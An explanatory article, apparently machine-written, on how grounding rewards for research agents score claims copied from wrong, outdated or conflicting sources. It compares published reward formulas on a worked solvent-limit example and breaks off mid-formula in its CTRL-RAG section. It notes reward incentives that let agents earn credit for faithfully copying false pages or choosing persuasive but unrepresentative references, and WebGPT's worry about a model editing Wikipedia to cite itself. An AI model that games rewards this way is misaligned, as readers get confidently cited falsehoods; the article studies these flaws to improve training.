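# Rewarding faithfulness to sources that are wrong, outdated or contradictory

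## How does a report that matches its sources differ from a report that is true?

A research agent is a language model that searches the web repeatedly, reads pages and writes an answer or a cited report. Most large AI companies offer one. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from nine such systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Moonshot AI. The products differ but increasingly share one loop, which *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) summarises as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize. In the retrieval step, a search engine returns pages for a query and the system gives their text to the model, which can then write from those pages as well as from what it learned in training.

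A report consists of claims, single statements that are true or false. Many claims carry a citation, a link to the page that should support them. To check a report, evaluators first split it into claims. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o do this, with instructions to make every claim readable on its own, for example by replacing "she" with "Mary". A claim checker, usually another model, then decides whether a page supports each claim. Support is often a matter of degree. One passage in their data mentioned a period of 10 to 30 days in which most chestnuts ripen. A model turned this into the claim that those days are the best time to harvest, and the checker scored the claim 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human judges also disagree. Two annotators who labelled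 the same 100 claims agreed about support on 78 of them and about truth on 87.

Developers also use such checks in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model receives an outcome reward only when its final answer matches a reference answer. DeepResearcher, an agent covered in the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), learned to search the live web from feedback on outcomes. A model receives a grounding reward when the pages it retrieved support its claims. Where no simple rule can do the scoring, developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to do it.

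Claim checkers often check claims against the retrieved text. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instructs its checker to treat the search results as the "factual baseline" and to count a direct contradiction of them as a factual error, which works as long as the search results are right.

### Faithfulness and correctness

A text is faithful if it agrees with its sources, whether or not they are right, and correct if it agrees with the facts. Fadeeva and colleagues apply this distinction to single claims, calling a claim faithful if the retrieved passages entail it and true if established, verifiable knowledge supports it.

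In an invented example, someone asks an agent for the current safety limit on a solvent in drinking water. Page A, an article from 2019, gives 10 micrograms per litre. Page B copies the figure from page A. Page C, which the regulator published in 2026, gives the limit now in force, 5 micrograms per litre. There are four possible cases, depending on whether the agent's claim matches its sources and whether it is true.

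| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The agent reads page C and writes 5 | The agent reads pages A and B and writes 10 |
| **Unfaithful** | The agent reads pages A and B but writes 5, from memory | The agent reads pages A and B and writes 50 |

The agent that writes 10 makes the mistake that is hardest to catch, because its citation works and the cited page contains the number. Only evidence from outside pages A and B will expose the error. The agent that writes 5 from memory is right, but a claim checker will reject its answer because the number appears on neither page the agent read.

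Which pages the agent read can change whether a claim is faithful without changing whether it is true. If the agent had read only page C, "the limit is 10" would be unfaithful. If it had read all three pages, 10 and 5 would each have a supporting page, so a checker that requires only one would pass either number.

In real answers, some combinations of truth and faithfulness are more common than others. Fadeeva and colleagues gave small models passages from Wikipedia and labelled each claim in their answers as true or false, and as faithful or unfaithful to the passages. For one model, Llama 3B Instruct, 91.0% of claims were true and only 37.3% were faithful, so more than half must have been true without support from the passages. That share is inflated because the prompt asked for equal amounts from the passages and from the model's own knowledge, but it still shows that checking only for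 support can reject many true claims. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, used the same four combinations to label sentences from answers to queries on Tencent's search engine, and later trained a reward model on the labels. One annotator marked whether each sentence matched its documents, and another, who could consult the web, marked whether it was correct. Ma and colleagues attribute faithful but incorrect sentences to inaccurate or outdated documents, and sentences that are neither faithful nor correct to fabrication or misunderstanding.

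### How a source can fail

Page A gives the wrong number for the question, and the agent would see the same number in each of three possible cases. If the limit was already 5 in 2019 and the article's author misread a table, page A was false when written. If the limit was 10 until the regulator lowered it in 2026, page A was true and is now outdated. If 10 is, and always was, the limit for industrial wastewater, page A is true but about something else.

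Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, gives a precise way to tell these cases apart for facts that a rule sets, such as legal limits. The right value is a function *G*(*q*, *j*, *t*, *d*) of a quantity, a jurisdiction, a time and a definition, and an answer is correct only if it equals *G* for the inputs in the question. An outdated number is the value of *G* at an earlier *t*, and a number for something else is the value for another quantity, place or definition. Feng tested this on the income limits for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. These limits differ from state to state. Asked for Oklahoma's limit for parents in July 2025, the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly answered 41%, which was Iowa's current limit, Oklahoma's limit in 2018, and Oklahoma's limit in 2022 under a different way of counting income. Feng proves that when two documented sources share a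 value, no procedure that has only the question, the answer and the list of rules can tell which source the answer came from. Likewise, the date, place and definition for a bare 10 on a web page have to come from the text around it.

Part of the error can come from how the claim is worded. "In 2019 the limit was 10" may be both faithful to page A and true. "The limit is 10" drops the date, but a lenient checker will still pass it. Ma and colleagues give an example in which the question is when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The document correctly says the novel was published in 1949, and the answer says he wrote it in 1949, when he actually wrote it in 1948. A strict checker should reject that answer because publishing a book is different from writing it, while a checker that matches names and years will pass it. Strict checking doesn't help when the page was false when written, because a claim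 can match the page exactly and still be false.

Some faults in a source become visible only when another source contradicts it. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected 458 queries, ran most of them through Google, and had trained annotators read about nine results per query and classify the disagreements. In 62 cases some pages were out of date. For example, pages on how many countries recognise same-sex marriage gave 35, 37 and 38, depending on when they were written. Only 5 cases involved misinformation, such as a page that gave a television season's release date as May 30, 2017, which according to another page was the day the season ended. In 115 cases the pages held conflicting opinions or research findings, where there may be no single right answer. In another 115 they answered different readings of the question and could all be true. A search for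 when Toyota "first" came, for instance, returned 1933, 1937 and 1955, and the full articles concerned different company divisions and car launches.

Outdated pages thus outnumbered false ones by twelve to one. Cattan and colleagues warn that this mix does not reflect ordinary searches, because they drew their queries from collections prone to conflict, including one built around fast-changing facts. They also think that search engines push misleading pages out of the top ten. The method detects only disagreement between sources, so a false statement that every result repeated would have looked like no conflict.

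Page B is an example of that last problem. It is an echo, a page that restates a claim without adding evidence for it. An agent that finds pages A and B has two sources that agree, and neither page shows any sign of a problem. But both pages have the same evidence root, the original source to which a set of pages traces back, which here is page A itself. If the agent also finds page C, counting pages favours 10 by two to one, while counting roots gives a tie.

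In a memory conflict, a retrieved page contradicts what the model learned in training, while in a source conflict, two or more retrieved pages contradict each other. An agent whose training data ended in 2025 may have learned 10, and when it opens page C it faces a memory conflict in which the page is right. An agent that learned 5 and opens page A faces a memory conflict in which the page is wrong. An agent that opens both pages faces a source conflict, whatever it learned in training. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, names newer information as a common cause of memory conflicts, which is a reason to prefer the page unless the page is the outdated source. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) adds conflict within a model's own memory, where the model gives different answers to the same question in different words. Such a model may not have a consistent answer to compare with the page.

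### Measuring the gap

Counts of contradictions show the difference between matching sources and being true. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had eleven research agents write encyclopedia articles on 100 subjects. Each subject had a recent Wikipedia "Good Article", one that had passed a review against published standards for sourcing, neutrality and coverage. Wang and colleagues told the agents not to read Wikipedia, then counted contradictions in two ways.

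To compare a report with its sources, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the report's statements and the web address that each one cited. A program fetched each cited page, and the model marked the statement as supported by the page, contradicted by it, or neither. To compare the report with Wikipedia, the model listed the facts in the Good Article. For each fact, the program selected the ten most relevant statements in the report, and the model checked whether they agreed with the fact or contradicted it. The table gives the results for five systems, with the share of statements that their cited pages supported. LangChain is an open-source framework that runs on a model of the user's choice.

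| System | Contradicts its cited page | Contradicts Wikipedia | Cited page supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 2.94% | 24.69% | 7.34% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 3.14% | 10.45% | 67.60% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 3.95% | 9.12% | 57.44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 4.23% | 7.62% | 66.98% |
| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | 6.87% | 10.41% | 61.44% |

LangChain with GPT-4.1 contradicted its own citations less often than any other system but contradicted Wikipedia more often than any other. Ranking the systems by how rarely they contradicted their citations would therefore have put the least accurate one first. All nine systems with both figures contradicted Wikipedia more often than their own citations.

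Wang and colleagues attribute such conflicts to unreliable sources or to hallucination, meaning statements that the model made up, so 24.69% is not simply the rate at which the agent copied bad pages. The support column suggests that much of it came from hallucination, or at least from uncited material. GPT-4.1 cited very little, and a statement without a proper citation can hardly contradict a cited page. If the percentages all cover the same statements, then at most 7.34% of them could be both faithful to a cited page and wrong, which is less than a third of 24.69%. The rest would have come from somewhere else, such as GPT-4.1's memory, pages that it read but did not cite, or cited pages behind a paywall that the program could not open. The percentages may not all cover the same statements, though, because Wang and colleagues define the Wikipedia rate as a share of statements but describe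 a matching process that starts from Wikipedia's facts.

The Wikipedia column has other problems. A Good Article can itself be wrong, or a few months behind the web. Some agents also read the article that served as the answer key, despite instructions not to. Perplexity's agent cited it for 33.77% of its statements, Gemini 3 Pro for 23.35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 14.74%, and these three systems had the fewest contradictions of Wikipedia. No other system exceeded 5%. Isolating the error that page A causes would require counting the statements that their cited page supports but Wikipedia contradicts, and Wang and colleagues report the two rates separately.

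A laboratory test removes some of this noise, because the experimenters plant the false pages and know the right answer. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models sets of passages in which some evidence was false, much of it written by GPT-5 to match the style of the genuine passages. They scored whether each model answered correctly and, separately, its faithfulness, meaning the share of its claims that any passage supported, whether true or false. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had the highest faithfulness of the seven, at 89.9%, but answered correctly 38.6% of the time. GPT-5 had a faithfulness of 83.2% and answered correctly 61.5% of the time.

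## How does a reward for supported claims score a claim copied from a false page?

A grounding reward checks claims against pages, so an agent that accurately copies a wrong number from a false page tends to get as much reward as one that copies the right number from a good page. The rewards differ only if the calculation also uses something besides the page, such as a reference answer.

### From a report to a reward

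The calculation usually has five steps: extracting the claims, finding the pages they cite, checking support, combining the results into one number, and updating the model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two in detail for language models trained at Thomson Reuters for legal, tax and journalistic work. A judge model reads a whole paragraph and splits it into self-contained claims. A program then collects the paragraph's citations and fetches the cited documents. If the paragraph has no citations, its claims count as uncited.

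The third step matters most for a false page, because developers often tell the claim checker to ignore its knowledge from training. The checking prompt in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a training method for research agents, includes the instruction "do not use outside knowledge". *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives a similar instruction to a judge that evaluates finished reports. A checker that learned the correct solvent limit in training would still have to accept "the limit is 10" if page A supports it. The instruction is reasonable because a checker's training data can be older than the page, as it could be with page C.

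*Dr.Credit*'s prompt forbids its checker to count a plausible inference as support, while the other prompt allows its judge to accept a reasonable one.

In the fourth step, some designs average over claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a response with *T* claims, of which *F* pass the check, earns *F*/(*T* + 1), plus a bonus that grows with log(1 + *F*) and another if a judge prefers the response to one from a reference model. For a response with nine claims that all pass, the first term is 9/10, or 0.90. Adding a made-up claim that fails the check lowers this term to 9/11, about 0.82. Adding a false claim copied from a page that the checker relies on raises it to 10/11, about 0.91, and also raises the logarithmic bonus. Such a reward can also ignore relevance. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a similarly built reward, called FactGRPO, and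 found that a supported claim irrelevant to the question earned as much as one that answered it.

Other designs use a gate, a condition that blocks some or all of the reward when a response fails it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives a response a reward of 1 if it contradicts none of a set of retrieved documents and 0 if it contradicts any.

Most of the designs discussed here update the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and Thomson uses a close relative of it. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question, even if half the attempts were false.

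### Four reports on the solvent limit

Suppose an agent answers the solvent question four times. The first report gives 10 and cites page A, the 2019 article. The second gives 5, the limit now in force, and cites page C, from the regulator. The third is longer and gives both limits, 10 in 2019 and 5 now, citing page A for the old figure and page C for the new one. The fourth gives 5 from the agent's memory and cites nothing.

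Three rules could score these reports. A cited-page rule compares each claim with the page it cites, gives 1 if the page supports the claim and 0 if not, then averages the scores. A contradiction rule compares each claim with every page the report cites, adds 1 if any page supports the claim, and subtracts 1 if any page contradicts it. A reference rule compares the final answer with a reference answer, which is 5 here.

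| Report | Cited-page rule | Contradiction rule | Reference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, citing page A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, citing page C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 in 2019 and 5 now, citing both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 from memory, no citation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cited-page rule and the contradiction rule both give the false report and the true report the same score. The contradiction rule also penalises the agent for mentioning the disagreement. When the agent cites both pages, page C contradicts 10 and page A contradicts 5, so each claim gains a point and then loses it. An agent that left out either page would keep full marks.

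That zero depends on the checker comparing numbers and ignoring dates. A checker that read the dates would treat "10 in 2019" and "5 now" as compatible and give the longer report full marks. But dates help only when one page is out of date. If page A were also from 2026 and wrong, the two figures would conflict, and a careful checker would penalise a report that repeated both as fact. The agent could avoid the penalty by writing "according to page A", if the extraction step kept those words.

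If the four reports form one group, the cited-page rule gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each report with citations gets an advantage of +0.58, and the uncited one gets −1.73. Training therefore pushes the model equally towards "10, citing page A" and "5, citing page C", and away from the uncited report, which is true. Under the contradiction rule, the two reports with one figure get +1, while the one that explains the change gets −1, the same as the uncited one.

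Only the reference rule pushes the model away from 10. But it gives the uncited answer full reward, so the model has no reason to show its evidence. The rule also depends on the reference being correct. If somebody wrote the answer key in 2019 and nobody updated it, the key would list 10 and only the outdated report would get any reward. An open-ended research report usually has no single reference answer.

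*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* checks for contradictions against up to ten pages found by searching Google with an existing response to the same prompt, not against the pages the model cites. The scores for the solvent question would therefore depend on that search. If it returned only pages A and B, the report that gives 10 would earn 1 and the other three would earn 0. If it returned only page C, both reports that give 5 alone would earn 1. If it returned all three pages, a verifier that ignored dates would find a contradiction in every report that contained a number, and an agent that wrote "I don't know" would earn 1. When most pages are sound, the rule works as intended. In tests on long answers, it cut the share of incorrect claims by the model Qwen3-8B from 61.9% to 37.5%.

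### Where truth enters three published rewards

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a medical agent that searches clinical guidelines, drug databases and research abstracts, then writes a list of evidence claims and an answer. They wanted to stop agents from answering from memory and adding citations afterwards. When they trained the agent with an outcome reward alone, its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims that had no citation or did not follow from the cited passage rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. Their own reward has four parts:

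reward = accuracy × gate + 0.2 × validity + 0.5 × faithfulness + 0.1 × conciseness

Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 if not. A small model estimates the probability that a cited passage entails each claim. Faithfulness is the average of those probabilities if every claim scores above 0.7, and −0.5 otherwise. The gate is 1 when faithfulness is positive and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer earns no accuracy credit unless the cited passages support all of the evidence claims. Validity is the share of searches that returned relevant material. Conciseness falls from 0 to −1 as the agent uses up its allowed searches.

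With this reward, the share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%. The gate accounted for much of the drop, since the share was 12.8% when the researchers removed the gate but kept the faithfulness term. The reward depends on truth only through the reference answer. The faithfulness term doesn't compare a passage with anything outside it, and a claim that cites several passages gets the highest of its probabilities, so a cited passage that contradicts the claim doesn't lower its score. The reward also subtracts a little for each extra search, including one that might have turned up page C.

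*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces Citation-aware Rubric Rewards for questions that require an agent to find several facts in a chain. Before training, a language model splits each question into short statements with blanks for the names the agent has to find. A statement passes if the agent's final response fills in its blanks, if the cited web pages support the completed statement, and if other statements that passed connect it to the final answer. The rubric reward is the share of statements that pass.

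The names do not have to be the right ones. Zhang and colleagues note that a name the agent identifies need not equal the true one from which the question was built. For the solvent, the statement would be "the current limit is ___", and an agent could fill in 10, cite page A and pass. Truth comes in when they combine the rubric reward with an outcome reward:

reward = 0.7 × outcome + 0.3 × outcome × rubric share

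The outcome is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer earns nothing, however well the agent cites it. A wrong attempt can still lower the reward of a correct one, because the program divides each rubric share by the highest share in the group, even if the attempt with that share gave a wrong answer. Suppose a correct attempt passes two of four statements while a wrong attempt, built entirely on bad pages, passes all four. The correct attempt's share becomes 0.5 and its reward is 0.85. It would have earned 1 if no other attempt had passed more statements. In tests with a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, was 18.9% with the outcome reward alone and 24.8% with the combined reward.

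In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) also give wrong answers a score of zero. They multiply a score for citation quality, which includes whether each page supports its claim, by a check on whether the answer is correct. They used the combined score to improve an agent's written instructions, not to train the model.

The factuality reward in Thomson doesn't use a reference answer. The judge compares each claim with the documents cited in its paragraph, and the claim gets a fixed score: 1.0 if the documents entail it, 0.5 if they partly support it, 0.1 if it is uncited, 0.05 if the cited documents are irrelevant, and 0 if they contradict it. The reward is the average over all claims. The next table applies the three published formulas to the four solvent reports. It assumes that entailment is certain wherever a page contains the number,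 that every search returned relevant pages, and that all four agents searched equally often, so it leaves out conciseness.

| Report | MedAgent-R1 | Citation-aware Rubric Rewards | Thomson factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, citing page A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5, citing page C | 1.70 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 in 2019 and 5 now, citing both | 1.70 | 1.0 | 0.5 or 1.0 |
| 5 from memory, no citation | −0.05 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

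The MedAgent-R1 formula and the rubric formula both rank the cited 5 above the cited 10 only because of the reference answer. The MedAgent-R1 formula scores the false report with a citation 0.75 higher than the true one without, while the rubric formula scores it 0.7 lower. Without a reference answer, the MedAgent-R1 formula would give either figure 0.70. Thomson's factuality reward already works that way.

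The Thomson score for the longer report depends on how the agent arranges its text. If the two figures are in one paragraph, the judge checks both claims against both documents, piece by piece, until it reaches a verdict. If the judge read page A first and ignored the date, it could mark "5 now" as contradicted, for an average of 0.5. If the agent put each figure in its own paragraph with its own citation, both would pass. Comparing two sources in one paragraph is therefore riskier for the score than citing them in separate paragraphs.

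Thomson also has a step called claim propagation, which can reward claims that follow from a false one. If a claim has no supporting document but follows from claims that do, a second judge promotes it to "entailed". Suppose the agent cites page A for the false claim that the limit is 10 micrograms per litre, then adds without a citation that a well with 7 meets the limit, which is also false. The second claim follows from the first, so its score rises from 0.1 to 1.0.

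Another part of the Thomson reward discourages an agent from citing one source repeatedly. It divides the number of different sources by the sum of the square roots of how often the agent cites each. Citing page A twice gives 1/√2, or 0.71. Citing page A once and page B once gives 1, even if page B only copied page A, because a copy with its own web address counts as a new source.

Thomson's training also includes other rewards. A completeness reward checks reports against points that subject experts wrote down, so if an expert had listed the limit as 5, it would favor the correct figure. Another reward teaches the model to identify which paragraphs of a court ruling a later ruling has overruled, which is a form of checking for outdated sources. In its legal research training, the model also searched licensed collections, not the open web. But on some tasks without documents, the judge grades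 only the quality of the reasoning. Chen, Parker and colleagues leave correctness to the grounding rewards because a judge that cannot look things up cannot verify facts reliably. Agreement with a document then substitutes for correctness, even if the document is wrong.

### When copying more makes a report less true

A short calculation shows when this matters. Let *f* be the share of a report's claims that the agent takes from its sources, *p* the probability that such a claim is true, and *q* the probability that a claim is true when the model supplies it some other way, for example from memory. Pick a claim at random. With probability *f* it came from a source and is true with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *f* it came from elsewhere and is true with probability *q*. Adding the two cases gives

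P(true) = *f* · *p* + (1 − *f*) · *q*

Suppose a grounding reward raises *f*, the share of claims copied from the sources, from 0.8 to 1. If 90% of copied claims are true (*p* = 0.9) and 60% of the model's other claims are true (*q* = 0.6), the overall share of true claims rises from 0.84 to 0.90. With *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.7, it falls from 0.46 to 0.40. Every increase of 0.1 in *f* changes the share by 0.1 × (*p* − *q*), so more copying helps whenever the sources are more reliable than what the model would otherwise write. Copying from imperfect sources can therefore raise accuracy, and copying from good ones can lower it if the model's own knowledge is better.

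An average over many questions can hide the second case. If 90% of questions are like the first case and 10% are like the second, the overall share of true claims rises by 0.048, even though the agent becomes less accurate on that 10%.

The formula assumes that the agent copies accurately, that all claims matter equally, and that each claim has one origin, although a model may find on a page what it already knew. It also ignores length. An agent can raise *f* by deleting claims it can't support, which changes the share of true claims as the formula predicts but gives the reader less information. Deletion can still be good. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, training with the contradiction reward cut the average number of claims in a model's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

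The most doubtful assumption is that *p* and *q* stay fixed while *f* rises. Training changes which pages an agent opens and cites as well as how closely it follows them. In the first case above, the gain would disappear if *p* fell below 0.84 as *f* rose to 1. *MedAgent-R1* provides some evidence that a grounding reward makes an agent depend more on what it retrieves. Replacing the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy by 17 points for the agent trained with the gate and by 5 points for the agent trained on outcomes alone. Because the replacement passages were irrelevant rather than false, the test doesn't show how the agent would treat a plausible error.

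### The warning in WebGPT

Researchers worried from the start about rewarding claims copied from false pages. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to search the web with Bing, quote passages and write answers that cite them. People compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer.

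The citations were mainly meant to help the people comparing answers. Judging whether an arbitrary claim is true is hard, and Nakano and colleagues argued that judging whether sources support it is much easier and leaves less room for disagreement. They did not ask labellers to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if it was common knowledge or was backed by a reliable reference. Labellers also rated how trustworthy each reference was, but the reward model was trained only on their overall comparisons, so source quality affected training only by influencing those comparisons.

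Nakano and colleagues distinguished false statements that a model makes because it falls short of its training objective from those that the objective encourages, which they called imitative falsehoods. More data and computing power would not remove imitative falsehoods. Under the cited-page rule, "10, citing page A" is one, since a perfectly trained agent would still write it. The researchers thought WebGPT produced fewer of them than GPT-3 because Bing filtered out some bad sites and the labellers' instructions favoured reliable ones, but WebGPT still quoted some very unreliable sources. It answered truthfully 75% of the time on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, but when asked whether dreaming of making a wish would bring success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

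Nakano and colleagues called references "far from a panacea", because their procedure gave a model a reason to pick references that labellers would find convincing, even where these gave an unfair picture of the evidence. In the terms of the formula, *p* could fall during training while every citation still passed. They expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions, and suggested debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides of a claim. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that having models cite their sources would eventually not be enough to evaluate factual accuracy. Nakano and colleagues also considered the risk that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create its own reference. They judged this risk very low for WebGPT, which could only search and follow links.

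A few months later, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about GopherCite, a system that backs its answers with exact quotations from search results. They gave the model documents from any source, and wrote in their summary that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". But they told human raters to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false, whatever the quotation contained. The newer checking prompts lack this instruction. A rater who knew the new solvent limit would have rejected "10, citing page A", while a checker under the *Dr.Credit* prompt would have to ignore that knowledge.

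## Why train models to follow their sources at all?

Developers reward models for following pages because answering from memory can be unreliable. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text, and stores them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, point out that weights can hold only so many facts and that those facts go out of date. An agent whose training data ended in 2025 could not have learned the solvent limit that the regulator set in 2026, but it can read page C. Memory can be poor even on encyclopedia-style questions. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) asked the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, without giving it any documents. It got 43.4% right and 44.6% wrong.

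Ponkshe and colleagues tested how far search can make up for a small model's limited memory. They pretrained models on ordinary documents with search queries and retrieved text inserted. With search, their 400-million-parameter model answered more questions correctly than SmolLM3-3B, a conventional 3-billion-parameter model, did without search, although pretraining SmolLM3-3B had taken about 6,700 times as much computing. But compared with conventional models pretrained with the same amount of computing, the search-trained models did worse without documents and followed documents more closely, including ones edited to be false, such as a passage that moved Einstein's birth from 1879 to 1889.

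Other kinds of training can weaken a model's tendency to follow its sources. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites evidence that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to carry out requests, can make it rely less on a text that conflicts with its memory.

Claims are also easier to check when they come from a cited page. If an agent writes 10 and cites page A, the reader can open the page and see that it dates from 2019, but if the agent answers from memory, the reader has to start a new search. This only helps readers who open the links.

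### Tasks where following a false text is right

In many tasks, the user wants to know what a text says, or what follows from it, whether or not the text is true. The table shows some requests that involve page A, assuming the current limit is 5.

| Request | Right response |
|---|---|
| Summarise, translate or simplify this article | Keep the figure of 10 |
| What limit does the file I uploaded give? | 10 |
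| What did the article claim? | That the limit is 10 |
| If the limit were 10, would a well with 7 meet it? | Yes |
| Write a story set in a town where the limit is 10 | The characters live under a limit of 10 |
| What is the limit now? | 5 |

If a contract sets a late fee that the law forbids, a summary still has to give the fee as written, perhaps with a warning. A model that silently replaced the fee with a legal one would hide the problem from the person who needs to know about it. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses legal summaries as its example of work in which any distortion of the source does harm.

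Writing fiction requires the same ability. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) tested whether older models could write stories in which a false statement is true. Mistral-7B-OpenOrca mostly wrote stories in which one character believed the statement but it was still false. GPT-3.5 often mentioned the statement without building the story on it.

Following a source can mislead people who ask questions about the world. In May 2024, a search engine's answers included advice to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham and Tran trace the glue to a joke on a forum and the rocks to a piece of satire, so the search engine repeated its sources accurately. Including the glue would have been correct if the task had been to summarize the forum thread.

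FaithEval, a benchmark with 4,992 questions, measures whether models stick to a supplied text. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes it, describes three tasks. The model should say that the answer is unknown when the text lacks it, report the conflict when the text contradicts itself, and answer from the text even when it contradicts common sense. The last task has 1,000 multiple-choice questions adapted from school science tests. Si and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 96.3% of these questions correctly without a passage. When given a false passage, it chose the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. The task counts the passage's answer as correct, so a model that always gave the true answer would score zero.

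Si and colleagues regard this as a failure that gets worse as models learn more. Scores on the task fell from 56.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 45.2% for the 72-billion-parameter version. The larger model is worse for someone summarising a file but better for someone asking about science.

### CANOE: a reward for answering from false passages

Si and colleagues used a method called CANOE to train models to follow passages. They took about 30,000 facts from Wikidata, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Super Mario, country of origin, Japan". GPT-4o then wrote questions and passages based on the facts, and each fact's object served as the reference answer. The final training set had 10,000 samples of four types.

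| Type | Samples | What the passage contains |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2,000 | A direct statement of the answer |
| Reasoning-required | 2,000 | A chain of two to four facts that leads to the answer |
| Inconsistent | 1,000 | Passages for up to three different questions, in random order |
| Counterfactual | 5,000 | Any of the above, with a similar but wrong name in place of the answer |

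Despite their name, the inconsistent samples mix passages written for different questions. They train a model to find the relevant passage, not to handle two passages that give different answers to the same question.

In CANOE, the reference answer is deliberately false for half of the samples, because a model that could answer from memory would not need to read the passage. If GPT-4o had replaced Japan with South Korea in one of these counterfactual samples, the model would have to answer "South Korea" to match the reference answer. MedAgent-R1 and Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, by contrast, rely on the reference answer to tie the reward to the truth.

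The model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. The reward has three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

reward = accuracy + proxy + format

Accuracy is 1 if the short answer exactly matches the reference. For the proxy, a program replaces the passage with the model's long answer and asks the question again. The proxy is 1 if the model then finds the reference answer. Format is 1 if the response has the required layout. In the Super Mario example, a well-formatted response that gives South Korea in both answers earns 3, and one that gives Japan in both earns 1, so training, which uses a variant of GRPO with seven attempts per question, would favour South Korea.

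Si and colleagues added the proxy because rewarding only short answers led the model to copy fragments of the passage, even when asked for a summary. GPT-4o rated the quality of that model's long texts at 23.5 out of 100, compared with 79.7 for the model trained with the full method.

CANOE raised the score of Llama-3-8B on FaithEval's counterfactual task from 52.0% to 74.6%. Averaged over 11 sets of tests, the model's score rose from 47.7 to 70.3, above GPT-4o (58.8) and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 (67.1). Replacing CANOE's counterfactual samples with true ones lowered average accuracy on short answers from 73.1% to 67.8%. CANOE also raised the share of responses that contained the right answer from 44.8% to 51.7% on ordinary questions with noisy search results.

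Si and colleagues also asked the FaithEval science questions without a passage, and the trained models did about as well as before training. They conclude that CANOE preserves factual accuracy, but this test shows only that the facts are still in the models' memory, not whether the models use them when a passage contradicts them. The tests with deliberately false passages don't settle that, because they all counted the false answer as correct. The noisy search results don't settle it either, because nobody chose those passages for being false.

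Other researchers share CANOE's aim. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides another large set of passages with swapped names for training models to follow their context. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) introduces ProbeRAG, which uses a small classifier on a model's internal activity to detect statements that conflict with what the model learned, then trains the model to pay more attention to them. On questions with several false facts in the passage, ProbeRAG raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that matched the passage from 22.5% to 87.7%, compared with 74.2% for CANOE. The same classifier could in principle flag passages that may be wrong, but ProbeRAG uses it only to strengthen the passage's influence.

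### CTRL-RAG: a reward for depending on the documents

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, measure faithfulness without a claim checker. Their reward asks how much less likely the model's answer would be if one document were missing. A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, given the text before it. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-likelihood of the whole answer. The program computes this number twice and takes the difference:

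*E* = log-likelihood with all documents − log-likelihood without document *d*

Here *d* is the supporting document whose removal lowers the log-likelihood most. The training data mark which documents support the answer. The reward then depends on *E*, the number of tokens *T* and a threshold *τ*:

reward = *E* / √*T* if *E* is greater than *τ*, and 0 otherwise

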